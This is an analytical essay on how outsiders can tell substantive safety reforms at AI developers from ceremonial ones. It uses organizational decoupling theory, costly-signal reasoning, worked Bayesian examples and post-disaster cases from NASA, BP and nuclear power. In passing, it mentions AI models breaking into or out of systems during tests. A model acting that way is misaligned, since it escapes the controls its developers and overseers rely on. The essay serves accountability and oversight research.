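# Telling substantive safety reform from ceremonial compliance at AI developers

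## Why organizations adopt reforms they do not carry out

AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), that train advanced general-purpose AI models. After a safety incident, such as a model breaking into a computer system during a test or a product harming its users, the developer usually announces reforms. It may form a board safety committee, rewrite a policy, reorganize a team, pause some training or hire an outside auditor. Regulators, customers and the public have to judge these reforms from outside. They can read the announcement, but they cannot attend the meeting where managers decide on a release or see which test results the company set aside.

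A substantive reform changes what a company's people and systems do in a way that could reduce the risk the reform addresses. Ceremonial compliance means adopting the visible form of a reform while daily practice stays much the same. The term applies whether the company never meant to change or meant to and failed, because the result is the same for the people exposed to the risk.

Safety frameworks and system cards are important in judging AI developers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards each capability requires. A system card, which the developer publishes with a model, reports the model's safety tests and their results. The developer writes both, so comparing them roughly means checking its commitments against its own account of how it kept them.

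Sociologists and management scholars have long studied the gap between what organizations say they do and what they actually do, mostly in schools, hospitals, government agencies and large corporations. Their research explains why this gap is common and why it often persists without anyone lying.

### Legitimacy and the shielding of daily work

Most later work starts from the argument Meyer and Rowan (1977) made in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Field researchers kept finding that staff often broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the standard theory, which held that organizations build departments, rules and reporting lines because these coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan asked why organizations keep adding formal structure when it does so little of what it is officially for.

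Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy, the belief of regulators, customers, staff and the public that an organization is acting properly. Laws, professional schools, public opinion and the courts' notions of negligence determine which departments and programs a well-run organization is expected to have. An organization that has them finds it easier to borrow money and keep its supporters, and it faces fewer awkward questions. Without them, it looks careless even if its results are good. Meyer and Rowan called these shared expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand, not that they are false.

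Several of their examples concern safety. Once environmental safety becomes a recognized field, an organization needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety program. It needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because without the signs it risks a charge of negligence or, at the extreme, closure of the building by the state. Economic forecasts serve a similar purpose. Perhaps nobody reads or believes them, but when a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts as proof that they followed a prudent procedure.

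Adopting the expected structures creates a new difficulty, because the expectations are too general to fit every case. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Expectations from different sources also contradict each other. An organization that enforced every one of its rules would slow its own work, and strict inspection would only put the failures on record. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and found drawbacks in each. The organization can refuse the expectations and lose support, cut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is defective. After a public incident, that concession does little further harm because everyone has already seen the defect. This may partly explain why promises of reform come so quickly.

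More commonly, organizations separate their formal structure from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In their account, managers hand the work to professionals without looking closely at it, state goals vaguely, and avoid collecting data on results, as hospitals do when they try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection continues, but as a formality. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials and categories at face value, because relying on them is more stable and certain than inspecting.

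Decoupling is less likely where outsiders can easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect an automobile and reject it, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. They grouped research and development units with schools as organizations whose output is hard to appraise. An AI developer belongs in both groups. Its customers learn within minutes whether a model writes working code, but nobody can tell that quickly whether the model would help with a rare catastrophe. By this reasoning, decoupling is more likely in a developer's safety work than in its product work.

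The 1977 paper supports this prediction with examples and propositions, but it contains no measurements of how often organizations decouple. Meyer and Rowan also declined to call decoupling harmful on balance, since people who trust one another to act in good faith may do better work than people under constant inspection.

### A rule that nobody follows and a rule that does not work

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds of decoupling that researchers had long treated as one. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organization's rules require and what it does. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rules, but doing so does not achieve the goal for which the organization adopted them.

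In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires testing before every release whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor launches early, the schedule tightens, and a manager rules that the new model is a minor update that does not need the test. The company skips the test but leaves the framework unchanged on its website.

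Now suppose the team runs the test on every model, on time, and prints the score in the system card. The test consists of multiple-choice questions from biology textbooks, which do not measure the dangerous ability, talking an untrained person through laboratory steps that usually go wrong. In this example of means–ends decoupling, everyone has complied, but the company knows hardly more about the danger than it did before.

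Skipped tests and badly chosen tests have to be detected in different ways. An auditor with access to the company's records can find a skipped test by comparing the list of releases with the list of results, and even an outsider may notice that a system card has no entry where the framework requires one. A compliance check will not find a badly chosen test, because the company has broken no rule. Finding it requires someone who understands the danger well enough to recognize that the test misses it.

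Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two kinds. Organizations face growing demands to account for themselves, so a policy that exists only on paper is harder to sustain. They respond by carrying out the policy and by monitoring and evaluating it, even where nobody can tell whether it works. The organization becomes more complex internally, moves from one reform to the next without making progress, and diverts resources from its core goals. A developer in this condition could truthfully report that it had completed a dozen reforms, even if nobody could tell whether they had improved safety.

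Their claim about which gap is more common rests on a critical review of existing research, so it should count as an informed judgment. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reached a similar view after a systematic search of articles published between 2000 and 2021. Their cases include a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources to a joint project but missed its goal, and the British police service, where a policy in favor of part-time work only marginally increased the number of part-time posts. They argue that closer monitoring moves organizations from symbolic adoption to real implementation, and that the remaining failures then tend to be practices that do not achieve their goals. Pressure on AI developers to prove that they follow their frameworks could have the same effect, which would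 be worthwhile but would not show whether the frameworks require the right things.

### A measured case: share buybacks

Decoupling is hard to measure because the researcher has to observe both the promise and the practice across many organizations. Share buybacks in corporate finance are a rare case where this is possible. A company's board approves a written plan to purchase a stated number of the company's own shares, and the company announces it to the press. Investors usually welcome the news as a sign that managers are confident about the future and that spare cash will go to shareholders instead of to acquisitions and executive perks. But the plan does not commit the company to buy at any particular time, or at all.

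*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies at a time when shareholders were demanding more control over managers. The companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each plan, the researchers tracked purchases for five years and calculated each year what proportion of the available shares the company had bought.

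Firms bought back an average of 9 percent of the available shares a year. If the shares available in any year are the ones still unbought, that pace completes about 38 percent of a plan in five years. Under the buyback plans they had adopted in the preceding ten years, firms in the study had left an average of 57 percent of the shares unbought. Another reform of the same era was the long-term incentive plan, which tied executives' pay to the share price. In 54 percent of those plans, the company never granted any shares.

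Westphal and Zajac expected that whether a company carried out its announced buyback would depend partly on the chief executive's power over the board, since buying back shares takes cash out of the chief executive's hands. They built an index of that power from four measures: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what proportion of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also examined whether a company's directors sat on the boards of other companies that had announced plans and not fulfilled them. The table gives estimates from their basic statistical model, which allows for company size, debt, industry and other financial differences.

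| Difference between companies | Change in the proportion of a plan bought per year (average: 9 percent) |
|---|---|
| Chief executive's power over the board higher by one unit, about one standard deviation | −0.4 percentage points |
| Companies that share a director with the firm bought nothing under their own plans, compared with buying everything | −2.0 points |
| The same, for companies linked to the firm through the board of a bank or other financial institution | −1.6 points |
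| The firm had earlier left an executive incentive plan wholly unused, compared with using it in full | −1.0 point |
| Cash flow per share higher by one dollar | −0.2 points |

Companies with more powerful chief executives bought less, as expected, but the effect of power alone is small, about two points of a plan over five years. Power matters more when a firm has ties to companies that did not carry out their plans. In the fullest model, a firm with ties to companies that bought nothing buys 2.2 points less per year than one with ties to companies that bought everything, if its chief executive has average power, and 3.4 points less if that power is one unit higher. Westphal and Zajac concluded that directors carry between companies the knowledge that a plan can be announced without being fulfilled, and that powerful chief executives use this knowledge. If companies had failed to buy because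 they were short of money, those with more cash should have bought more, but the last row shows that they bought slightly less.

Large institutional investors did not prevent any of this. Companies with more of their stock held by pension funds, banks and mutual funds bought back less of what they had promised, although the link faded in the fullest model. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied the executive incentive plans using ten years of data on more than 400 corporations. They found that investors could react favorably to a plan even if the company never put it into effect. Adopting a plan for show also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control. A ceremonial reform can therefore do harm by reducing the pressure that might have produced a real one.

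A low rate of purchase does not prove that a company meant to deceive, however. Westphal and Zajac acknowledged that a lawsuit or a price war can change a sensible plan, though they doubted that such events could explain a pattern across hundreds of firms. David Ikenberry, a finance professor who worked on a later study, said in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* that the vast majority of programs are well intentioned and that only a handful of companies announce buybacks to mislead the market. The two findings are compatible, because purchases can fall far short of plans in general even if few plans are outright fakes.

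Buybacks are also easy for outsiders to check, since anyone with the right database can count the repurchased shares afterwards, but there is no such count for AI safety. If investors with money at stake kept rewarding plans that companies did not fulfill, people who watch AI developers have little reason to trust their first reaction to an announcement.

### Decoupling without bad faith

The buyback research focuses on one powerful person who has an interest in doing nothing. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, thought this picture too simple, because large companies have many managers who read the same situation differently. They studied the social and environmental responsibility policies of 17 multinational corporations. Using ratings from outside agencies, they grouped the companies into pairs and trios from the same industry, each with at least one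 company that carried out its policies and one that mostly did not. They interviewed 169 executives to learn how managers saw the matter, and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives, to understand the pressures on the companies.

Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. When outsiders knew much less than managers about what went on inside the company, managers decoupled deliberately if they thought it served their interests. Crilly and colleagues called this "faking it". When outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gap could arise without anyone planning it, which they called "muddling through". Headquarters issued a policy, but managers disagreed about what the world expected of them, and the local answers they each worked out did not add up to the policy. An executive at a chemicals company told the researchers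 that diverse opinions build conflicting values, "and we can't manage everything from the center."

Both conditions hold for AI developers. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, which makes faking possible. The demands on the companies also conflict. One regulator may want a full account of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, while security officials want the same details kept secret and business customers want the model soon. A safety team may also lack the staff or computing power to run every test that the company's framework lists. Crilly and colleagues chose their companies for contrast, so their study cannot show how common either pattern is, but it does give a reason not to infer a motive from a gap between policy and practice. A company that is muddling through may need clearer priorities and more staff, which will do little for one that is faking.

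Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony creates "is in no way fraudulent". People inside a decoupled organization commonly believe in its purpose. They keep up formal appearances, but they also work informally, sometimes against the rules, to make things work.

### When practice and policy move

A ceremonial reform can become substantive. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) traced this change inside a government agency in a post-communist country. Officials first adopted a formal procedure for show and went on making decisions in the old way. But the agency also hired people who believed in the procedure, and as they gained influence, practice moved toward the official rules. An AI developer that hires a safety team mainly for appearances may likewise have, after a few years, employees who take the job seriously and know where the problems are. One agency is not enough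 to establish how often this happens, but the case suggests that outsiders should revisit an early verdict of "ceremonial", particularly when the people in charge of the work have changed.

Organizations can also follow a practice without formally adopting it. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, pointed out that the classic theory assumes outsiders cannot see what an organization does, whereas many practices are now visible. An organization whose practice is visible gains little by pretending to do something else. It may instead follow the practice but keep it out of written policy, so that nobody comes to expect it and the organization can drop it later.

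Desai tested the idea on community policing, using a nationwide panel of American law enforcement agencies. Agencies that practiced it more were more likely to have a formal policy on it. The connection was weaker where an agency faced competing pressures and had more reason to keep its options open. Desai also predicted that powerful outside groups would push agencies to write down what they were already doing, but the data did not support this.

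The equivalent among AI developers would be a company that lets outside experts test every major model before release but leaves the practice out of its safety framework. Someone who read only the framework would think the company less careful than it is. The company's record of testing might lead people who watched only its releases to count on the practice continuing, though the company could end it before the next launch without breaking any rule of its own.

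## How much a visible action tells an outsider

When an AI developer announces a reform, how much outsiders learn about what goes on inside the company depends on what a company with no intention of changing would have done. If such a company would have formed the same committee and published the same policy, outsiders learn almost nothing from seeing them. They do learn something from a reform that such a company would have found too burdensome to adopt. Economists worked out this reasoning for job applicants, and political scientists later used it to study threats between governments.

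### Why the cost has to fall harder on the insincere

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. All applicants will say they are good, so the employer learns little from the claim. Applicants can also get an education. In Spence's example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but the employer can still learn from it if productive people need less time, money or effort to get it.

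Suppose less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a set level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the level raises a worker's pay by 1. If the level is 1.5, the more productive workers reach it because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the less productive workers don't because they would have to spend 1.5. Any level between 1 and 2 separates the groups, so the employer is right to treat reaching it as a sign of productivity.

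A lower requirement can fail to distinguish the two groups at all. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer asks for only 0.4 units of education. It pays 1.5, the average worth of all applicants, to those who have it and 1 to those who do not. Everyone then gets the education, because even the less productive applicants spend 0.4 to gain 0.5. No one skips it, since the employer would take that as a sign of low productivity. Spence concluded that a job requirement can last indefinitely while conveying no information.

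Sixteen companies signed the same eight voluntary commitments on AI, which the White House drew up in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on how far it had carried them out, and the scores ranged from 13.3 to 83.3 percent. An outsider who knew only that a company had signed could not have predicted whether its score was high or low. Knowing when it signed would have helped, because earlier signatories tended to score higher.

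A costly signal is an action that a company without real commitment would find too expensive or too binding to take. Spence showed that a signal can't separate two groups if it is equally costly for both, so a large expense alone is not enough. A developer that gives $20 million to university safety research spends the same amount whether or not it means to change. By contrast, letting an outside evaluator delay the next launch requires little sacrifice from a company that would have waited for the results anyway, but a large one from a company that planned to launch regardless.

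An action that would distinguish sincere companies from others may also be unavailable. Spence imagined a case in which people could acquire education only in lumps of one unit or three. One unit is so easy that less productive people would acquire it too, and three are too demanding even for more productive people, so education can't signal productivity. AI developers have a similar difficulty if their only choices are issuing a press release and shutting down their research. Limited pauses, outside audits and binding deadlines are useful to a sincere company partly because they demand more than a press release but less than a shutdown.

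### Paying now and paying later

A government that is bluffing will claim to be serious, just as an unqualified job applicant will claim to be qualified. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their threats believable. They can sink costs, which means paying now for something like mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish them for breaking, in which case they lose nothing if they keep their word. For an AI developer, the computing time lost by stopping a training run is a sunk cost. A developer can tie its hands by signing a contract that lets customers leave without penalty if it skips an audit.

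In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon found it puzzling that real crises do not always follow this logic. This may be partly because real actions mix the two kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible.

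Leaders may also prefer to leave themselves a way out, and *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that they do in practice. AI developers have the same preference. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety commitments, citing competition. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), the new policy in effect lets the company release models it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A published policy constrains a company only if someone can penalize the company for changing it.

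*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. Installment costs fall due over time, whether or not the sender keeps the promise. The sender incurs reducible costs at once but can recover them by following through. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

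Quek also tested how convincing people find each kind. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war unless its neighbor withdraws from a disputed territory. The threat came with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". The participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | Average rating in Quek's experiments at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
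|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

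A low-cost signal was more convincing than a costless one for only one of the four kinds, reducible costs. With the other three, Quek suggested, a small gesture may reveal that the sender is unwilling to make a larger one. For installment costs, even the difference between a costless signal and a high-cost one was too small to rule out chance.

These ratings of imaginary countries show what people find convincing, which may differ from what is reliable. In earlier experiments, Quek had people play a signaling game for money. Players he had given stronger resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, so the signal was informative, but their opponents gave way just as often without it. Stock market investors made the opposite mistake when they rewarded companies for announcing share buybacks that the companies often did not carry out.

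### Two early signals from AI companies

In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with its model GPT-4. Researchers received the card well, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a wider signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among competitors. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. People learned more about OpenAI from the ChatGPT launch, which it had not meant as a message, than from the deliberate message of the card.

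Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. "Decoding Intentions," a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee.

The judgment about Claude is weaker than the one about the system card. Outsiders could see that Anthropic waited, but they could not see how much revenue it gave up or whether the product would have been ready sooner. A company whose chatbot needed three more months of work would also have waited, without giving up any revenue.

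### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this kind of comparison explicit. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the action if the reform is substantive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the reform is ceremonial. A ratio of 1 means the action gives an outsider no evidence either way. The further the ratio is above or below 1, the more the action should change the outsider's mind.

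These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers. Suppose an outsider starts with a 40 percent chance that a reform is substantive. The odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. The company then halts its largest training run at real cost. The outsider thinks half of the companies making a substantive reform would do this, but only a tenth of those making a ceremonial one. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and the new odds are 0.67 × 5, or about 3.3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 3.3 ÷ 4.3, or about 77 percent.

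| What the outsider sees | Probability if substantive | Probability if ceremonial | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the reform is substantive (40% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company forms a new committee | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 43% |
| It forms no committee | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| It halts its largest training run at real cost | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 77% |
| It does not halt the run | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 27% |
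| It misses a promised publication date | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 16% |
| It meets the date | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 64% |

With these numbers, a new committee is only weak evidence of sincerity, because most companies would form one either way. The absence of one tells an outsider more. Halting the run is strong evidence of sincerity because very few insincere companies would do it, even though only half of the sincere ones would. People who read a company's announcement tend to ask whether a serious company would act this way, but they also need to ask how often an unserious one would.

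The result also depends on the starting estimate. If two people initially put the chance that the reform is substantive at 20 and 60 percent, the halted run raises their estimates to 56 and 88 percent. They still disagree, but both now think the reform is more likely substantive than not. The new committee alone would raise their estimates only to 22 and 63 percent. The rule cannot supply the right inputs, but people who disagree can use it to find out whether they differ about the company's past or about what the new action means.

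### What makes an action informative

An action is strong evidence of substantive reform if a company making a ceremonial reform would rarely take it. One reason a company might avoid an action is that it would harm the company, particularly if the company could escape the harm by giving up its stated principle. In 2026 Anthropic was in court with the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the dispute as raising questions such as whether language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons. A judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, but until then the company could not be sure of relief. A company that held its limits on military use only for show would have had good reason to drop them.

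A company that expects to change its mind is also less likely to take an action that is hard to reverse. But outsiders learn little from an action's cost or reversibility if they cannot check that it happened. A company can claim to have spent six months on secret safety tests when it has run none. Outside verification makes such a false claim risky.

Failure is easier to see when a company names who is responsible and sets a date. The system card for OpenAI's o3 model names the Safety Advisory Group as the internal body that reviewed the safety results. A named executive with the power to stop a launch would have more at stake, because journalists and courts could later ask that person why the launch went ahead. A company that promises a report "in the coming months", rather than by a set date, can repeat that promise for a year without breaking it.

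Test results are informative only if they could have come out badly for the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card includes a standard test of whether the model refuses forbidden requests. The card states that OpenAI's recent models pass almost perfectly and that the test no longer gives a useful signal of incremental changes. A good score therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The admission is more informative than the score, since a company interested only in appearances could have published the score without comment.

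The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Property | An action that tells little | An action that tells more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sponsoring a safety conference | Delaying a flagship model while a competitor's is on sale |
| Difficulty of reversal | A policy that managers can edit on the website | A contract that gives customers refunds if the company drops a safeguard |
| Outside verifiability | "We tested the model thoroughly" | An outside evaluator reruns the tests and publishes the results |
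| A named person with power to stop work | "Our leadership takes responsibility" | A named safety chief must sign each release, and the company publishes every refusal |
| A date | "We will share more soon" | The full incident report will appear by March 1 |
| A result that could embarrass the company | A score on a test that every recent model passes | The number of times staff bypassed a safety check that year |

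Few actions have all six properties, and some of the properties are useful only in combination. A deadline is of little use if outsiders can't tell whether the company met it. A named safety chief may be powerless if the chief executive can replace that person the day before a launch.

### Where the reasoning can go wrong

Companies often announce several reforms at once, and these may not be separate evidence. If the same managers chose the whole package at one meeting, a company willing to announce the first reform would probably have announced the others as well, whatever its intentions. Suppose a press release contains five reforms, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the five were independent evidence, they would raise a 40 percent chance of substantive reform to about 84 percent. If announcing the first guaranteed the other four, the package would count as one observation, and the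 chance would rise only to 50 percent. An outsider should ask what each further item adds once the earlier ones are known. An action six months later, when public attention has moved on, usually adds more than another item in the original announcement.

Spending is a weaker signal when a developer is rich. A new institute that would use up a small company's budget may cost a large one less than a day's revenue. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may see costs differently from governments. Assigning senior researchers or computing power to safety, or delaying a launch, is better evidence than spending, because even a very rich developer has a limited supply of both resources and can lose its lead by launching late.

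A signal also becomes less informative once companies learn that it works. Imbrie and colleagues treated OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a step beyond public statements. By late 2026 such cards were routine at OpenAI, whose *Deployment safety* page included one for an image generator and several updates to earlier cards. Outsiders can now infer little about a company's commitment from its publishing a card, although failing to publish one would be a bad sign. The cards are still useful to readers, who can compare their contents from one model to the next.

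Pauses could also become less informative. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and if customers and regulators reward such pauses, other companies may announce short ones at convenient moments. In the example above, halting a run raised the estimated chance of substantive reform to 77 percent because only a tenth of ceremonial reformers would do it. If four tenths of them did, the estimate would rise to only about 45 percent. Outsiders would then have to look at details that are harder to copy, such as how long the pause lasted and what the company had to fix before it resumed.

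A company's past is harder to copy than any single action. Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to send, from "indices", which they cannot alter. A service record is an index because nobody can change it afterward. A developer can copy a competitor's committee in a week, but it cannot quickly acquire a five-year record of publishing bad results on time. Spence designed his model for people who enter the market rarely and so have little reason to build a reputation. AI developers return to the same regulators and customers with each release, so breaking one promise can make the next less credible, provided that somebody keeps track.

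Outsiders can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real reform because it is secret. A developer that has strengthened its defenses against theft has good reason not to publish the details, and CSET lists this conflict between transparency and security as a drawback of costly signals. Suppose outsiders would see no sign of change after 60 percent of substantive reforms and 80 percent of ceremonial ones. If they initially put the chance that a reform was substantive at 40 percent, seeing nothing would lower it to 33 percent. That justifies some doubt but is far from proof that nothing changed. An inspector who can examine the work in confidence would help more than further guessing from outside.

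Companies may also make large sacrifices for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer might halt a training run because the model was learning poorly, or because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. Spence described a similar problem with education. If education is productive enough, everyone invests in it, and it may no longer distinguish one person from another. Security measures that also protect a developer's trade secrets are worth buying for commercial reasons alone.

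Real actions often both hurt and help the developer that takes them. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defenses first. Anthropic clearly lost sales by withholding its most capable model from the general market, but it also gained closer ties to important companies and publicity for the model's power. The decision is therefore evidence of substantive reform, but weaker evidence than the lost sales alone would suggest.

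Even an expensive action that a developer had no reason to take except safety cannot rule out means–ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a practice that doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a developer can delay a launch for a month, at great expense, to run tests that miss the danger.

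## What became of safety reforms after disasters in other industries

NASA, BP, the US nuclear power industry and Boeing all promised safety reforms after disasters. Investigators with access to internal records and staff later examined much of what the public could not see at the time. With their findings, we can revisit each announcement and ask what an outsider could have noticed early on.

### NASA after Challenger

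In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing seven astronauts. The presidential Rogers Commission investigated and concluded that NASA had no independent safety oversight. It called for a safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency, independent of the programs it oversaw and led by someone who reported to NASA's Administrator.

NASA created a headquarters safety office that July, and its new head soon began studying in-flight anomalies, overtime and shortages of spare parts. The reform was less complete than it looked on an organization chart. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that the head of the office had no direct authority and that safety work across the agency still depended on other programs for money.

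In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. An outsider could have learned this from the report. NASA did not centralize the funding then or later, so a program's budget determined how much safety work it could "buy" from a center's safety staff.

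Later reviewers repeated the warning. In 1999, after several close calls, an assessment team found that the safety organization was still not independent enough and that shuttle managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. In 2002, a task force found no safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. In 2000, NASA told Congress about a program of shuttle safety upgrades, but it rejected or deferred nearly all of them. Companies did much the same when they announced share buybacks and left them unfinished.

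At least one review failed to foresee the trouble. In 1996 NASA began moving much of its shuttle work, including safety duties, to a single contractor, and the government gave up tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points. An independent safety panel set up by Congress reviewed the contract that November and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks.

In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Over 22 years managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and they declined to seek images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this did not match reality.

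It is less clear whether the 1986 reforms never took hold or wore away. The weak safety office suggests the reforms were incomplete from the start. But the Center for Public Integrity quotes the same investigation as saying that Challenger-era practices, including schedule pressure and a silent safety program, "had returned" by the eve of the Columbia accident. Both may be true, since NASA never gave the office its intended authority and the extra care people took after Challenger may have faded. Outsiders could have spotted the missing authority within a few years, but they would have needed repeated inspections to see that people were taking less care.

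Ageing equipment and tight budgets could instead explain the loss of Columbia, and the investigators cited years of resource constraints and pressure from the space station's schedule. The two accidents also had different technical causes. NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th flight and Columbia on its 113th, and two losses are too few to show whether flying became safer in between. The main evidence against the reform is the records of who paid the safety staff and what they could stop.

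### BP after Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue fines, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP appointed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. Studies of auditors give reason to distrust reviews paid for by the company under review, but in the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the agency's chair called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible.

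The panel's January 2007 report centered on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, burns and similar injuries to individual workers. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside tanks and pipes so that they do not explode or poison people. Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal that the panel found BP had greatly improved personal safety but had mistaken the drop in its injury rate for a sign that its processes were safe too.

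BP's work on personal safety was real, but it did not control the risk of the kind of explosion that killed people at Texas City. This is an example of means–ends decoupling. A refinery can go a year without a serious fall while a pressure valve corrodes. Injuries are common enough to count every month, but explosions are so rare that a period without one is little evidence that a refinery is safe.

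The panel made ten recommendations, including that BP's board monitor process safety more closely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked for a director with expertise in process safety and for new performance indicators. On the day the panel reported, BP announced that it had already taken some of the recommended steps and would plan more after further review, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007). Outsiders could learn very little from this announcement, because almost any company in BP's position would have made it.

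A better clue came in October 2009, when OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, proposed fining BP $87 million. It alleged that BP had failed to fix hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed this.

Six months later, Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died, and the blown-out well caused the worst offshore oil spill in US history. When President Obama set up a commission to investigate, he listed "a breakdown of responsibility on the part of BP" first among the causes, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) noted, though the commission had not yet begun its work.

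The Baker Panel had examined BP's five US refineries, not its wells, so the spill doesn't prove that BP's reforms after Texas City failed, though people often cite it as proof. Offshore drilling has different hazards, equipment and staff, and another company, Transocean, owned the rig. The spill could have happened whether or not BP had fixed its refineries. OSHA's allegation is more direct evidence about the refinery. A reform at an AI developer can be just as narrow. For example, tightening network security after a model breaks out of a test would do nothing to protect the users of the developer's chatbot.

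### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The panel President Carter appointed to investigate recommended an industry body to raise standards, and the plants' owners formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's own account of its work, in the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), lists regular on-site evaluations of every plant, accreditation of training, analysis of incidents and help for plants that need it.

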